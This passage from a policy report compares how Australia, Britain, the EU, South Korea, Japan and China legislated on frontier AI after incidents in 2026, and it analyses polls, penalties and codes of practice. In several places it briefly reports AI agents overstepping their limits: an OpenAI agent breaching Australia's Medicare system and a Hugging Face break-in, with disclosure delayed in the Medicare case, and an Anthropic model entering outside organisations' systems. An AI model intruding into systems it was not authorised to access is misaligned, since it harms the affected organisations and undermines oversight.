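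This case fits Birkland's definition awkwardly, because the public and the government learned of the event three months after it happened. In practice, the focusing event was OpenAI's disclosure, and without it there might have been none. A government that relies on voluntary reporting therefore depends partly on developers to disclose the incidents that would justify regulating them.

Australian ministers commissioned a rapid review. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported on 25 September that AI laws starting in 2027 might include mandatory reporting of breaches. The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them on 10 November, although many committed it to very little. For example, Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) notes that the review asked ministers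 to "consider" mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules.

Albanese went further than the review the same day. He announced a law with a dedicated regulator and "significant" penalties for all frontier companies operating in Australia. The duties, as Lexie White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, sets them out, include these:

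- security controls during both development and deployment
- independent evaluation of models
- published safety frameworks
- prompt notification of incidents

The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. Prins Ralson, who heads the Australian Computer Society, questioned where the people capable of this work would come from, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government had not specified the penalties, and EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported no date for introducing the legislation.

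The Medicare breach probably changed what Australia proposed. In July the proposed mandatory rules covered electricity and water, and by November they also covered dangerous models. The Hugging Face break-in and reports of agents attacking government sites in the United States and Canada came in the same period and could also explain the change. But ministers presented the plan as a response to the Medicare breach, and its duty to report incidents closely fits OpenAI's delay in reporting that one.

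The government's new duties differ from the 2024 guardrails. They would fall on a small number of developers, most of them foreign, and would spare Australian companies that only use AI, which should make them easier to pass. Labor has a large majority in the House of Representatives but needs other parties' votes in the Senate.

### The attack on a British ministry

On 26 November 2026 Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, detected an intrusion and took a range of services offline. Payments continued, and the department had no evidence that personal data had been lost (Pylas, 2026, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*). Four days later Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attack was "AI-enabled". His office said only that the attack's speed and nature suggested this, and Burnham did not explain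 whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*).

Burnham proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department and set out principles of human control, transparency, independent verification and maximising benefits while reducing risks. He said he would seek a G20 agreement in 2027, but he did not commit to a law (Khan 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). The government had also resisted a law in October, when pressure was growing after the breach in Australia. Narayan, the AI minister, said then that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). An AI incidents amendment to the cyber security bill was already before Parliament when the attack happened.

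Britain's difference from Australia may have as much to do with who was to blame as with political will. In the Medicare case, a developer's own agent entered a government system and the developer kept quiet about it, so a law on developers was the obvious remedy. In the British case, an unidentified attacker apparently used AI as a tool, and nobody has said whose AI it was. The National Cyber Security Centre had also stressed that the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks did not exploit new kinds of weakness. On those facts, better defences are at least as natural a response as a law on frontier models, and supporters of such a law would have to argue that developers should have prevented the misuse.

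### Proposals, but not yet statutes

By 5 December 2026, Australia, Britain and the US Congress had not enacted a frontier law in response to these incidents. Australia had come closest, but had only made an announcement. The EU, South Korea, California and New York all adopted their laws before July 2026. So a law can pass without an incident of this kind, and there is no evidence yet that such an incident is enough to get one passed.

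It is too early to conclude much from the lack of statutes. The drug law took 87 days, even though Congress already had a bill, and the oil spill law took nearly 17 months. About ten weeks had passed since the first reports of the Medicare breach, and nine days since the attack on the British ministry. The Hugging Face break-in is a better test, because more than four months had passed since then. Even so, the incidents have been mild by historical standards. Thalidomide injured thousands of children, whereas the Medicare portal held statistics that have since become public.

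### What the polls measure

Pollsters find broad support for regulating AI in all three countries. Goldenfein and colleagues complained that the Australian plan was out of step with the more than 75 per cent of Australians who wanted regulation, and the University of Melbourne and KPMG found a similar figure in an international study. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. The American figures below come from Reuters and Ipsos, the Pew Research Center, and a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank.

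| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters and Ipsos, May 2023 | 4,415 US adults | Does AI pose risks to humanity? | 61% yes, 22% no |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | What would make you more comfortable with AI? (choose from a list) | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | About 1,000 Australians | Is AI regulation necessary? | 77% yes |
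| Gallup, April to May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed |
| Pew, June 2025 | 5,023 US adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |

The table shortens the questions, and the full versions measure different things. Pew's respondents could be worried about jobs or fake videos rather than frontier models. Only Gallup's question mentions a downside, which is slower progress in general rather than a higher bill or a lost job. None of the questions is about a particular law.

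They also do not measure priority. Gallup regularly asks Americans an open question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In 2025 answers about AI or technology came to roughly 1 per cent or less. A legislator who wants to be re-elected has to care about the voters who would switch sides over an issue, and these may be few. Suppose that 80 per cent of voters favour a bill and 10 per cent oppose it. If 1 per cent of the supporters and 10 per cent of the opponents would change their vote because of it, then:

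votes gained by supporting the bill = 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8 per cent of the electorate

votes lost by supporting the bill = 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.0 per cent of the electorate

The legislator loses slightly by siding with an eight-to-one majority, even before counting donations or lobbying. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) makes a related argument about company takeovers and executive pay. Business usually wins when few voters are following an issue, because its expertise and lobbying matter most then, and it loses much of this advantage once the issue becomes prominent.

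An incident can help a bill mainly by increasing the number of people who would base their vote on AI regulation. It may hardly change how many favour regulation, since most already do. If the share of supporters who would switch rose from 1 to 3 per cent in the example, supporting the bill would gain 2.4 per cent and lose 1.0. All the surveys above predate July 2026 and probably understate the priority voters now give to AI. Burnham called the growth in the issue's prominence since he took office that month "unbelievable", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

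### Are laws made in alarm worse?

Critics of legislating after an incident often argue that haste produces bad law. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is the standard example. After a series of attacks on people, the House of Commons took the bill through all its stages in one day. The Act banned certain types of dog largely by appearance, and courts spent years deciding which animals counted as pit bull terriers.

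Roberta Romano made a more careful version of the argument in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), about the American law that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. Congress took the law's main provisions from proposals that had been circulating for years, rather than inventing them in a panic, but Romano argued that existing research gave little reason to expect them to work. Her argument is a problem for anyone reassured by Kingdon, because a proposal that is ready when a crisis comes can still be wrong.

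The 1962 drug law drew similar criticism. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States each year fell from about 40 to about 16, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. Others replied that the fall began before 1962 and also happened in other countries. Few people now want to abolish the requirement to prove that a drug works.

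John Coffee answered Romano in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He argued that investors are numerous and disorganised while the financial industry is always organised, so reform can pass only when a crisis briefly gets the public's attention, and that waiting for calm would in practice mean having no law. His argument seems stronger for the United States, where many actors can block a bill, than for Britain or Australia, where a majority government could legislate in a quiet year. But neither country did so on frontier AI, and Australia dropped a proposal in its quiet year.

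Some terms in Australia's plan would cause trouble if enacted unchanged. The plan would require notification of "misaligned behaviour", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Chatbots do this in small ways every day, so unless the duty is limited to serious cases, the regulator will receive many useless reports. The review also suggested a new offence for a developer that fails to take "reasonable steps" to prevent its model from causing harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024, and the government published guidance on what companies should do to avoid liability. Nobody could yet write equally confident guidance for frontier models, because experts still disagree about which safeguards work.

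Romano would make hurried laws expire unless the legislature renews them. Coffee objects that renewal would come up after the public had stopped paying attention, when the industry would be strongest. A compulsory review that leaves the law in force avoids the worst of this, since opponents would have to win a vote to repeal it.

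## How the European Union enacted duties for general-purpose models

The European Union regulated frontier models through the AI Act, a bill that originally had no rules specific to them. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A model that could perform many tasks had no obvious place in this scheme because it had no single use. By the time the Act became law in 2024, it had a separate chapter on such models.

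### From the 2021 proposal to the December 2023 deal

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, began work on duties for general-purpose systems before OpenAI released ChatGPT. France, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, suggested them that May. On 6 December 2022, ministers agreed on a position that would have extended many of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, and left the details to the Commission. ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier, too late to have shaped much of the text.

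ChatGPT had a clearer effect on the European Parliament. Parliament's position of June 2023, passed by 499 votes to 28, included separate duties for "foundation models", roughly the same as general-purpose models. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, document their models and register them in an EU database. Developers of models that generated text or images would also have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

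Negotiators from the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then worked towards a single text in private meetings, which the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) calls "informal contacts". By October 2023 they favoured light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. In November France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper supported "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023) adds that their plan had no penalties at first.

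"Mandatory self-regulation" is close to a contradiction because, as The Decoder describes the plan, a code would have bound only the companies that signed up to it. An earlier version would have bound only the major developers, most of them American, and the three governments worried that customers would then trust smaller European developers less.

France and Germany also had companies of their own to protect. Mistral, a French start-up founded that spring, and Aleph Alpha, a German developer, both lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised Mistral and held shares in it. The companies argued that the law should regulate applications rather than models. A developer would prefer this, because most of the duties would then fall on its customers. The argument has some merit, since the same model poses very different risks in a hospital and a games studio.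 But neither can easily find or remove a dangerous ability the model acquired in training. In February 2024, after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Several members of the Parliament complained, because Mistral's supporters had presented the company as Europe's alternative to the American ones.

The objection was a serious threat because of the Council's voting rules. Most EU laws need the support of at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Governments that represent more than 35 per cent of the population can therefore block a law, provided there are at least four of them.

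Germany 19% + France 15% + Italy 13% = 47% of the EU's population

The three governments had more than enough population and needed only one ally, which could have been as small as Malta.

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after about 36 hours of talks over three days. The deal kept the binding duties. It also included the codes that the three governments wanted, but as a way of complying with the law rather than a replacement for it. Most open-source models were exempted from some duties, which suited Mistral. The ambassadors of all 27 governments endorsed the text in February 2024, the Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March, and the Council adopted it in May.

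### Why an open bill made the late addition possible

Once the Commission has proposed a law, the Parliament and the Council can amend it. They could therefore add duties for general-purpose models to the AI Act without persuading the Commission to start again, which saved a great deal of time. The AI Act took 32 months to get from proposal to deal. At the same pace, a separate bill on general-purpose models proposed in March 2023 would have taken until November 2025. By then Europe had held an election and appointed a new Commission, which proposed that month to delay other parts of the AI Act. A short bill might have moved faster, but it would also have been easier for opponents to defeat.

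France, Germany and Italy could not easily abandon the AI Act, because they had worked on it for two and a half years and wanted most of what it contained. The Act also gave negotiators more to trade than a bill on models alone would have. For example, the Parliament wanted to ban live facial recognition in public places, while governments wanted exceptions for the police. The final deal included both those exceptions and the duties for general-purpose models, though nobody has shown that negotiators traded one for the other.

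The EU case differs a little from Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which the people who succeed have a proposal ready. A bill was already available, but the duties for general-purpose models had not been worked out in advance. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment had not examined such duties, and negotiators settled some of the main terms, including the compute threshold, in the last weeks of the talks. This haste is probably one reason the duties are so general.

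### What developers must do

The Act's duties apply to "providers", meaning companies that offer a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under Article 51 of the text published by the Council of the EU, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A Q&A from the European Commission lists the number of users and access to tools among the criteria for designating a model below that threshold. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation, unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

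A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission should often be notified before a model exists. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides whether it is. A developer whose model the Commission has designated must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

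Articles 53 to 55 set out the duties themselves.

| Duty | General-purpose models without systemic risk | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes, unless open-source | Yes |
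| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Model evaluation | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | Yes |

The technical documentation describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the tests found. Regulators see it only if they ask. Companies that build on the model get separate documents, which must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. EU law lets companies copy works for data mining unless the owner has opted out, so the copyright policy must include a way to find and respect these opt-outs.

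A foreign developer's representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. If the representative has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why.

Frontier developers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also mitigate systemic risks from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" suggests that the duty begins before release. But the definition of a general-purpose model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

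Developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the article does not specify a number of days. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity.

These duties do not require a frontier developer to get a licence or any other permission before releasing a model in the EU, whereas an American drug company needs approval before selling a new drug. The regulator can intervene after release.

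### Powers and fines

The Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office, while national authorities enforce many other parts of the Act. The AI Office can talk informally with a developer before formally requesting information, and the developer must answer a formal request. If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. A scientific panel of independent experts can prompt an investigation by sending the office an alert.

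If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a developer that ignores one risks a fine.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover for companies with a turnover above €500 million and €15 million for smaller ones, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30 per cent of it. This is unlikely because the Commission must keep fines proportionate. Under *Article 101*, the Commission must also show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

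### The code of practice

The instruction to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives engineers little guidance, so the Act required the AI Office to organise a more detailed code of practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. They finished on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

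The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter requires developers to maintain, update and disclose documentation about their models, according to AGORA's summary, *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*. The copyright chapter requires them to obey robots.txt, the standard file website owners use to tell automated programs what not to copy, and forbids them to get around paywalls.

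The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it writes a framework for managing risk. For each model, the developer must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and normally brings in outside evaluators. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it or hold the model back. It also sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release.

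The code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

Under the code, each developer decides how much risk is acceptable, which was also a weakness of the promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024. But the AI Office receives each developer's framework and can challenge it, and a developer that cannot defend its choices may be in breach of the Act.

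Twenty-six companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed too, less than two years after they had lobbied against binding rules. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list.

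Companies have the same duties whether or not they sign the code, but signing changes how they show that they meet them. Google, which signed, can point to the code, while Meta has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing does not give a company the "presumption of conformity" that it would get from following an official European technical standard. With that presumption, the regulator would have to show that the company had broken the law. The main advantage of signing is that the company knows what the regulator expects.

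### Delay for others, but not for general-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Few of today's most capable models get this extra time, because developers replace their models so often.

Opponents sought a delay after the law was enacted but before the duties took effect. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause that would have covered general-purpose models as well as high-risk uses. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed a package of amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, that would delay the high-risk rules.

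The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. Some of these rules will now apply from December 2027 and the rest from August 2028. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 states had told the Commission who their main contact for market surveillance was, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

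The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, along with the fines and the Commission's powers. The official reasons for delaying the high-risk rules hardly applied to these duties, since developers already had a code to follow and the Commission did not depend on national authorities. Politics probably also helped, because the high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and employers, whereas the heaviest duties for models fall on a few companies, most of them American.

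The amendments did make some smaller changes. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office also became the only regulator for most products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT. For these products, but not for the underlying models, it can inspect offices in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The amendments, which politicians presented as simplification, therefore gave the AI Office more power over frontier developers.

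### The first requests for information

Until August 2026, the AI Office could only talk to developers about compliance. The European Commission still calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says formal powers are for cases where they are not enough.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative until then. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The blog TIC's en la Web reports in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) that more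 than 30 companies received requests, and that the copyright questions went especially to developers that had stayed away from the voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content.

The Commission took a sharper tone in September as more became known about the summer's incidents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers that it was "high time" to get their models under control and added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

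In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that had to answer questions. The inquiries concern the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the limits of the EU's rules. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The AI Office could then demand an answer and threaten a fine, whereas a British official could only have asked again.

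Bot Mutiny notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies could point out that the definition excludes models still in development, and the Commission could reply that the duty to mitigate risk expressly includes risks from development. The answer matters beyond these two cases because some of the worst accidents may happen during testing.

The Commission had not announced a fine by early December 2026. Four months is too short to conclude much from that, given the steps that must come before a fine.

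### Criticisms and replies

Both companies and campaigners complain about vague wording. Terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" leave cautious developers unsure how much to spend and let careless ones claim they have done enough. Apart from the code, the Commission has responded mainly with guidelines. These suggest, for example, that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, which may take years.

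Keeping the details out of the Act was reasonable, because a statute that names particular tests dates quickly and a code is much easier to revise. But the quality of the rules now depends heavily on who revises the code and how often.

European companies have complained mostly about the burden, because start-ups cannot afford the compliance departments that large American developers can. Some critics add that the rules delay the release of new models in Europe, and the American government has pressed the EU to relax its technology laws. The burden on start-ups is easy to exaggerate, however, because a company that builds an application on someone else's model usually has none of these duties. A small developer with a model below the threshold mainly has to write documentation and deal with copyright. The most expensive duties apply to companies that can pay for enormous training runs, and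 those companies had already promised to do much of the same work. Mistral fits this pattern less well, because it is small beside its American rivals but wants to compete at the frontier.

The criticism of the AI Office's staffing is harder to answer. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. That is roughly one for each company that received a request for information. Britain's AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical specialists. A small unit also has to rely on companies to tell it what is going on. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from "a company blog post" and wanted the office to use its powers more actively.

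The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers, for complaints from the public and for companies that build on other developers' models. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money depends on later EU budget decisions. In the meantime, the office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models. These experts must be independent of every AI developer, which rules out many of the people who know frontier models best.

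## How South Korea, Japan and China legislated

The EU put its duties for frontier models in a general law on AI risks and backed them with large fines. South Korea and Japan instead passed laws that mainly promote AI, with small penalties in South Korea and none in Japan. China has bound developers since 2022 through rules written by government agencies, and has repeatedly put off a comprehensive AI law.

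### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Members of South Korea's National Assembly began introducing AI bills in 2020. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven of them into one bill, which supported the industry and adopted the principle "permit first, regulate later". Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to the principle. The bill got no further and lapsed in May 2024, when the Assembly's four-year term ended.

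The new Assembly's science and technology committee merged 19 bills from both main parties and dropped the disputed principle. The Assembly passed the resulting AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. Although the Assembly had impeached the president only twelve days earlier, 260 of the 264 members present voted in favour. The Act left many details to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which published a draft decree in September 2025, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The Act and the final decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

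*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes three sets of duties under the Act. Companies must tell users when content comes from generative AI. Operators of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare and lending, must manage its risks and keep it under human supervision. Developers of "high-performance" AI, roughly what other countries call frontier models, have separate safety duties. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a powerful model used in a hospital could fall under both the high-impact and high-performance rules.

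Officials called the safety duties a world first. This is true only among individual countries, because the EU's duties already applied.

The decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). That equals California's threshold and is ten times the EU's. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The developer of a covered model must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry.

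When the Act took effect, the ministry said that no model in the world met the standard, so the duties were binding law but initially applied to nobody. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, had already estimated that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the compute threshold. The ministry was therefore presumably relying on the conditions about technology and risk, which leave it much more discretion than a numerical threshold does.

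The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a developer does not risk even that simply by managing risks badly. The ministry must first order the company to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. Suppose that proper risk management costs a developer $2 million a year:

maximum fine ÷ annual cost of compliance = $20,000 ÷ $2,000,000 = 1 per cent

A company that considered only the fine would ignore the duty. The ministry can also inspect a company's premises and order it to suspend a service, and a suspension would matter far more than the fine to a business with millions of Korean users. But the fine for defying a suspension order has the same low limit, so compliance depends heavily on the company's wish to stay on good terms with the government.

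The ministry has also promised not to impose fines until at least January 2027. Until then, it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services in the country, has praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as an example for other governments (심 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*).

### Japan's law without penalties

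On the day the South Korean Assembly voted, a government panel in Tokyo settled the approach behind Japan's law. Jiji Press reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* (2024) that the panel wanted regulation only where the government could not expect companies to act voluntarily. It still wanted a statute so that officials could ask Japanese and foreign companies for information after a serious problem.

Japan's government introduced an AI bill in February 2025, and parliament passed it on 28 May. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's coalition had lost its majority in the lower house and needed opposition votes, which were easier to find for a bill that cost companies almost nothing. Both houses also asked for stronger measures against deepfakes in non-binding resolutions, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

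Japan's AI Promotion Act was meant to make the country the friendliest place to develop and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes it as a response to low AI investment and adoption. The official *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* states that businesses "shall cooperate" with government measures and must "strive" to become more efficient by using AI.

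Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act lets the government gather information, analyse cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. It does not provide for fines. Ministers can name a company that fails to meet its responsibilities, according to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*. DDG's *Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act* notes that the text never defines "cooperate" and that cooperation is not an enforceable legal duty.

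Japan has enacted an AI law, but it does not bind developers because a breach has no legal consequence. Public naming may embarrass a company, but governments can also name companies that break voluntary commitments. The Act does create firm obligations for the state. It set up a headquarters led by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member, and required a national AI plan, which the government approved in December 2025.

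A duty to cooperate might still work if companies complied with it, but in November 2026 a working group in Japan's Cabinet Office acknowledged that some businesses had refused to cooperate with government inquiries under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the group's proposals, adds that officials did not name the businesses or the inquiries. It is therefore hard to tell whether the refusals were serious, but they gave useful evidence to ministers who wanted stronger powers.

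### Japan moves towards penalties

The working group first met on 28 October 2026, and by 18 November it had outlined a binding regime. Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. Officials could demand information, recommend changes and issue orders. The regime would cover only AI that someone could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with weapons such as chemical or biological agents, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. For other risks, Japan would keep relying on existing laws and guidelines.

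The group wanted only "indirect" penalties. A company would be punished for refusing to report or defying the government after officials had stepped in, but not for neglecting safety as such. This is close to the South Korean arrangement. Officials do not have to define in advance exactly which precautions are adequate, but a careless company pays nothing if it complies once caught.

The rules would cover foreign providers if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. Most of the duties would probably not apply to companies that only built a regulated model into their own products. The group had not settled on a capability threshold, whether based on compute or any other measure.

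The developers who spoke to the group disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic's Japanese arm said that voluntary efforts were not enough and supported binding rules for the few companies at the frontier, including risk reports every six months. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose pre-release duties. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, was mainly worried that foreign competitors would escape the rules. The outline included several of the developers' requests, such as commitments to protect trade secrets and to fit in with foreign laws.

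On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the Act. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) links the change to the growing number of cyberattacks that use AI. Faisal's *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) reports that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and prison terms of up to a year for individuals. The maximum fine is about 30 times South Korea's, but only 0.006 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. Managers who work in Japan may worry more about the prison term. The government said it would submit the bill to the Diet but gave no date.

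### China's agency rules

China regulates AI services mainly through its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC, often together with other agencies, issues "provisions" and "measures" that are binding without a vote in the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The 2023 measures on generative AI, for instance, draw their penalties from existing statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those statutes have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings and order a company to suspend its service.

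| Rule | Applied from | Main duty | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | File details of algorithms that can influence public opinion | Content |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | January 2023 | Verify users' identities and label synthetic media | Content |
| Interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Complete a security assessment and file the service | Content, mainly |
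| Measures on labelling AI content | September 2025 | Put visible labels on content and hidden ones in files | Content |
| Measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents | November 2025 | Report serious incidents, usually within four hours | Cybersecurity |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law | January 2026 | Meet existing security duties, with higher fines | Cybersecurity |

The filing duty for generative AI covers services offered to the Chinese public that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any popular chatbot. The company tests its model and submits the results. Although this is called filing, in practice the company waits for the regulator's approval before launching. Baidu, for example, showed its Ernie Bot to invited users in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after regulators had approved it. By March 2025, 346 services had completed the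 process. The EU does not require comparable permission.

A technical document of February 2024 lists the 31 risks that the tests look for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, breaches of business ethics and infringements of personal rights. A developer draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer also draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. To stop developers from making a model refuse everything, the document also requires a test of at least 300 legitimate questions, of which the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

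These tests measure what a chatbot tells the public. Content rules overlap a little with rules on dangerous capabilities, since a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is more acceptable to censors and somewhat safer. But a model that is very good at hacking can still pass, and the measures do not cover models that a company develops or uses only internally. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, is the main official text on loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, and it is voluntary.

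### The comprehensive law that China put off

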